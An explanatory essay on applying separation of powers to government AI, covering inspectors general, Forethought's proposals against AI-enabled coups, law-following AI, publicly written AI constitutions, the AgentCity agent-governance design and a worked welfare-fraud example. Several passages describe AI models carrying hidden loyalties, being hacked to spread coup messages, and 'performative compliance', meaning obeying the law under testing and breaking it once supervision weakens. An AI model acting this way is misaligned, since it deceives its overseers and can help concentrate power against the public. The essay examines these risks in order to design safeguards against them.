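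An inspector general is independent only if the president cannot easily dismiss him. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in one night. Congress could put the AI inspector in its own audit body, the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot fire. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that this official may not carry out laws, because Congress can remove him, so an inspector there could report that a system was dangerous but could not order an agency to switch it off.

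Rozenshtein himself has doubts about nearly all of these proposals. Inspectors may come to side with the agencies they inspect. The government could classify a system to hide it from scrutiny, and officials could approve whatever it recommends without properly reviewing it. Members of Congress and judges may fully understand a system and still defer to the president. Courts could avoid the veto problem by ruling that due process already requires transparency and human oversight, but they would have to wait for someone to sue.

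### Several independent suppliers

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that armed forces develop their AI with the help of several independent companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI would not affect every weapon. Companies with equally capable models could have them monitor each other. The report also proposes that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that some orders require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Contracts would let both the company and the government block especially dangerous uses. The AI systems would alert outsiders if anyone asked for help with a coup.

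Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, which means calculating a short string of characters from its weights and storing copies in several safe places. If somebody later tampers with the weights, the model's fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies. The fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty built in during training, so Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well.

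Buying AI systems from several companies protects better against conspiracies than against honest mistakes. A conspirator would have to corrupt several companies, but models from different companies already share many mistakes without anyone arranging it. Having several suppliers is also not enough if everyone uses the same product. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military has several AI advisers, but most officers rely on the best one. Plotters hack that system and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support.

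Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that contracts are harder to remove because a government cannot change their terms by itself. That is true, but the Pentagon could put pressure on Anthropic without rewriting its contract, by barring other contractors from dealing with the company. Forethought argues more convincingly that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to find it easy, so even a removable safeguard may deter them if removing it would take time and attract attention.

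### AI that refuses unlawful orders

None of these measures replaces officials who refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents that would also refuse such orders and serve their users only within the law. They define agents as systems that do computer work as competently as human experts. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), two of these researchers argue that a government should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any power, and that the test should include orders to break it.

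*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains how the original proposal would enforce this. A government AI agent would need a certificate before it started work, because legal immunities often make it hard to sue the state afterwards. Some of an agent's unlawful acts would be void, so a pension it unlawfully cancelled, for instance, would legally have continued. The law would also place duties on the agent without giving it rights. Hernandez Delgado compares this to Spanish investment funds, which are not legal persons but have their own assets and can be fined. A regulator could likewise fine an agent's computing budget or revoke its licence to use computers.

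This check is fast because the agent could refuse an unlawful order immediately, while a court might take months to rule on it. But the agent's willingness to refuse comes from its training, so whoever trains it decides how firm that willingness is, and every copy is likely to misread the law in the same way.

The agent also needs to know what the law is. If it accepts the advice of government lawyers, the executive controls the check on its own power. But an agent that decides for itself can veto elected ministers without having been elected. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to follow court rulings and, where no court has ruled, to refuse irreversible acts until one does. This would slow the government down, but mostly in cases where acting quickly is dangerous.

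Law-following AI protects people only while somebody other than the executive makes the law. If Hitler had relied on such agents in 1934, they should have refused to carry out the murders of 30 June, which no law allowed. But his cabinet, which could make laws by itself, legalized the murders three days later and could have done so beforehand. Control over the law would be even more useful to a tyrant than it was then if every official were a machine that obeyed the law perfectly.

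Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a model obeys the law during tests and breaks it once supervision weakens. She would keep monitoring agents after deployment and restrict the ones that misbehave. She also thinks the proposal leaves open whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its purpose. An agent that follows the letter will find loopholes, while one that follows the purpose needs the moral judgment its designers had hoped to avoid.

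Existing law may also be a poor guide for AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a clerk who looks up one person's public records does little damage, but a system that looks up everyone's could map a whole country's political loyalties. Forethought adds that some preparations for a coup, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, might not be illegal at all. Even supporters of law-following AI are cautious in their claims. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

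### A constitution that the public writes

Anthropic already trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that the list makes the company's values easier to see but does not give them the authority of law, because no political community chose them.

He would have the public write the principles instead. A country would first teach people about AI, then collect their views through hearings and citizens' assemblies. A small group would draft the text in private, so that its members could compromise, and the public or an elected body would vote on it. Every powerful model in the country would have to be trained on the approved text. Companies might get some protection from lawsuits if they complied, or pay fines if they did not. Independent auditors would check the models in use.

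An AI Court would hear complaints that a system had violated the constitution. Suppose it found that a bank's model refused loans to qualified people in minority neighbourhoods more often than to similar white applicants. The ruling would go into a public collection of cases, and developers would train later models on it.

The public would gain a say that the provider could not simply take back, but the court would have little power over individual decisions. Abiri says that judges may not be able to follow a model's reasoning, and that companies cannot keep retraining models already in use, so rulings would mostly shape new models. The rejected borrower's case might help later applicants without getting her the loan. An ordinary court that could order the bank to reconsider would help her more.

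The proposal also reduces the benefit of having several suppliers. If every company must train on the same principles and cases, their models may all misread an unclear sentence in the same way. A government that chose the AI Court's judges could also steer every model in the country through that one institution, much as Hungary's government changed its courts by replacing judges. Abiri calls the scheme a thought experiment and admits that it depends on this training method working as its developers claim. He also doubts that small countries could enforce their own constitutions against global companies.

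### A separate reviewer

*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) builds on the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely's view that courts should usually trust legislatures but step in when politics shuts out a minority. Katyal sees a similar problem in AI, since a system trained on past decisions can keep repeating their discrimination, and the people it harms may have no say in its design. She therefore wants an institution separate from the AI to review its decisions. Where suing is too difficult, an independent body with court-like powers could review them.

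In two American cases, courts objected to decisions that the people affected could not check. In West Virginia, a contractor's secret algorithm cut the support of a woman with severe developmental disabilities from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. A federal court found that the contractor had not used "ascertainable standards". In Houston, teachers challenged software that scored their work. Experts who had seen the code concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The court accepted the teachers' due process concerns, and the case settled a few months later. A reviewer can therefore sometimes reject a decision because the people affected cannot check it, even without proof that the decision is wrong.

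In both cases the harm came before the review. Katyal's model for earlier review is the European Union's data protection law, which requires an impact assessment before an organization uses personal data in risky ways. The organization that decides to use the data normally does the assessment itself, even if it hires another company to process the data. It must consult an outside regulator only if it expects a high risk to remain. Katyal therefore overstates the assessor's independence when she describes it as separate from the organization that processes the data. An assessment by a body that could block the use would be closer to her own principle.

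### Three branches for AI agents

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a government for AI agents that belong to different people and do business with one another online. It would regulate an economy, not a country, but it has the most detailed separation of powers of these proposals.

- **Agents make the working rules.** A proposal needs five sponsors, and at least 60 per cent of agents must take part in the vote. The result becomes a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that anyone can read.
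- **Software carries out the rules.** It cannot change them. A monitor freezes any agent that behaves very differently from its usual pattern.
- **Humans judge.** A panel of at least five can freeze or unfreeze operations, amend the constitution, and punish an agent's owner by taking money the owner has deposited. It cannot propose working rules or run tasks.

An automatic test rejects unconstitutional rules before they take effect. But it covers only matters a program can measure, such as whether a rule stays within the budget, and it cannot assess whether a rule is fair. Agents cannot change the constitution or the voting procedure. Every agent has a human owner who bears the penalty for its misconduct, so the consequences in Bovens's accountability relationship fall on someone who cares about them.

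Ruan and Zhang planned 40 simulations with 200 agents each. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents and remove 20 of the most reputable ones. Further tests would use up to 1,000 agents. When they published the design in April 2026, these experiments were still in progress. They had completed only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts.

Even the full experiments would not test the hardest part of the design, the human judges, because a program with fixed rules would stand in for them. Ruan and Zhang say that the judges would become a rubber stamp if too few of them acted competently and in good faith. If most agents were hostile as well, no defence would remain. The design also assumes that it can trust four "clerk" agents, which register members, run debates, supply evidence and turn votes into code. If the agents that check one another's work all run on the same model,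 their checks could fail together.

### A welfare fraud system with separate powers

No proposal here is a complete plan for a government office, but parts of them fit together. Suppose a country with a million benefit claimants wants to use AI to find fraud, and gives each job to a different institution:

| Job | Who does it | AI model | Who can stop or correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules on fraud and penalties | Parliament | Company A's, to test drafts | Voters and a constitutional court |
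| Choose which cases to investigate | Welfare agency | Company B's | The tribunal, which can reject any case |
| Decide whether to impose a penalty | Independent tribunal | Company C's, to search documents | A higher court |
| Check a random sample of cases | Audit office that reports to parliament | None | Parliament |

Every accusation goes to the tribunal automatically, because people in Michigan often learned they had been accused only after the deadline for appeal. Payments continue until the tribunal rules. The judge reviews the original pay records and the claimant's evidence and writes down an initial view before reading the agency's analysis or consulting Company C's model.

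*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2026) gives a reason for keeping the agency and the tribunal apart. If the same body commits itself to an action and also interprets the evidence, it can interpret the evidence to suit what it has already decided to do, which the paper calls a "short-circuit". The paper also supports a separate branch for monitoring, which is the audit office's job here. In the paper's terms, a system of punishments assumes that most people comply, so the accuser must produce evidence that someone did not. Robodebt reversed this by making people prove they owed nothing.

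Suppose 10,000 of the million claimants commit fraud. The agency's model finds 8,000 of them, but also flags 2 per cent of the 990,000 honest claimants, or 19,800 people. About seven in ten of the accused are therefore innocent. If the tribunal judges independently and gets 5 per cent of the innocent cases wrong, it penalizes 990 innocent people. If it copies the agency's mistake in a tenth of those cases and judges the rest independently, the number rises to 2,871. If it reran the agency's model on the agency's records, it would penalize all 19,800.

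Judges also need enough time to review cases independently. Ten judges who each work 220 eight-hour days a year would have about 38 minutes for each of the 27,800 cases. At that pace, they would soon be tempted to accept whatever the agency said. Parliament could limit the agency to the number of cases the tribunal can hear properly, which is about 5,900 a year at three hours each. The agency would then have to bring its best cases and let at least 2,100 of the people it had correctly flagged go for that year. This is a real drawback, and a government in a hurry to save money would want to remove the limit first.

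### One change that would merge it again

**A change of ownership** could merge two of the models. If Company B bought Company C, it might put the same model into both products at the next update, without the agency or the tribunal signing anything new. The model would then no longer give the judge an independent second opinion, though the judge's own first view would still be independent. The tribunal's contract should let it keep the old version after a takeover until it finds another supplier.

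**A change in the law** could merge all three powers. Parliament would only have to add a sentence making the agency's guidance on the meaning of "fraud" binding on the tribunal. The agency could then write the rule, choose the cases and settle most appeals in advance, even though the three companies and the judges would remain in place. Parliament would at least have to vote for this openly, but a sentence in a long budget bill is easy to miss.

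**A change in software** could make the tribunal less independent of the agency without a sale or a vote. Suppose the two share a filing system, and engineers, perhaps to save everyone time, update it to put the agency's fraud score and summary at the top of every file. Judges would then see the accusation before forming a first view, and Company C's model would start from Company B's conclusions.

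The audit office has the best chance of noticing the new filing system's effects. Its staff work from the original records, so they would begin to disagree with the tribunal more often. However, they could not overturn penalties themselves and would have to persuade parliament to act.
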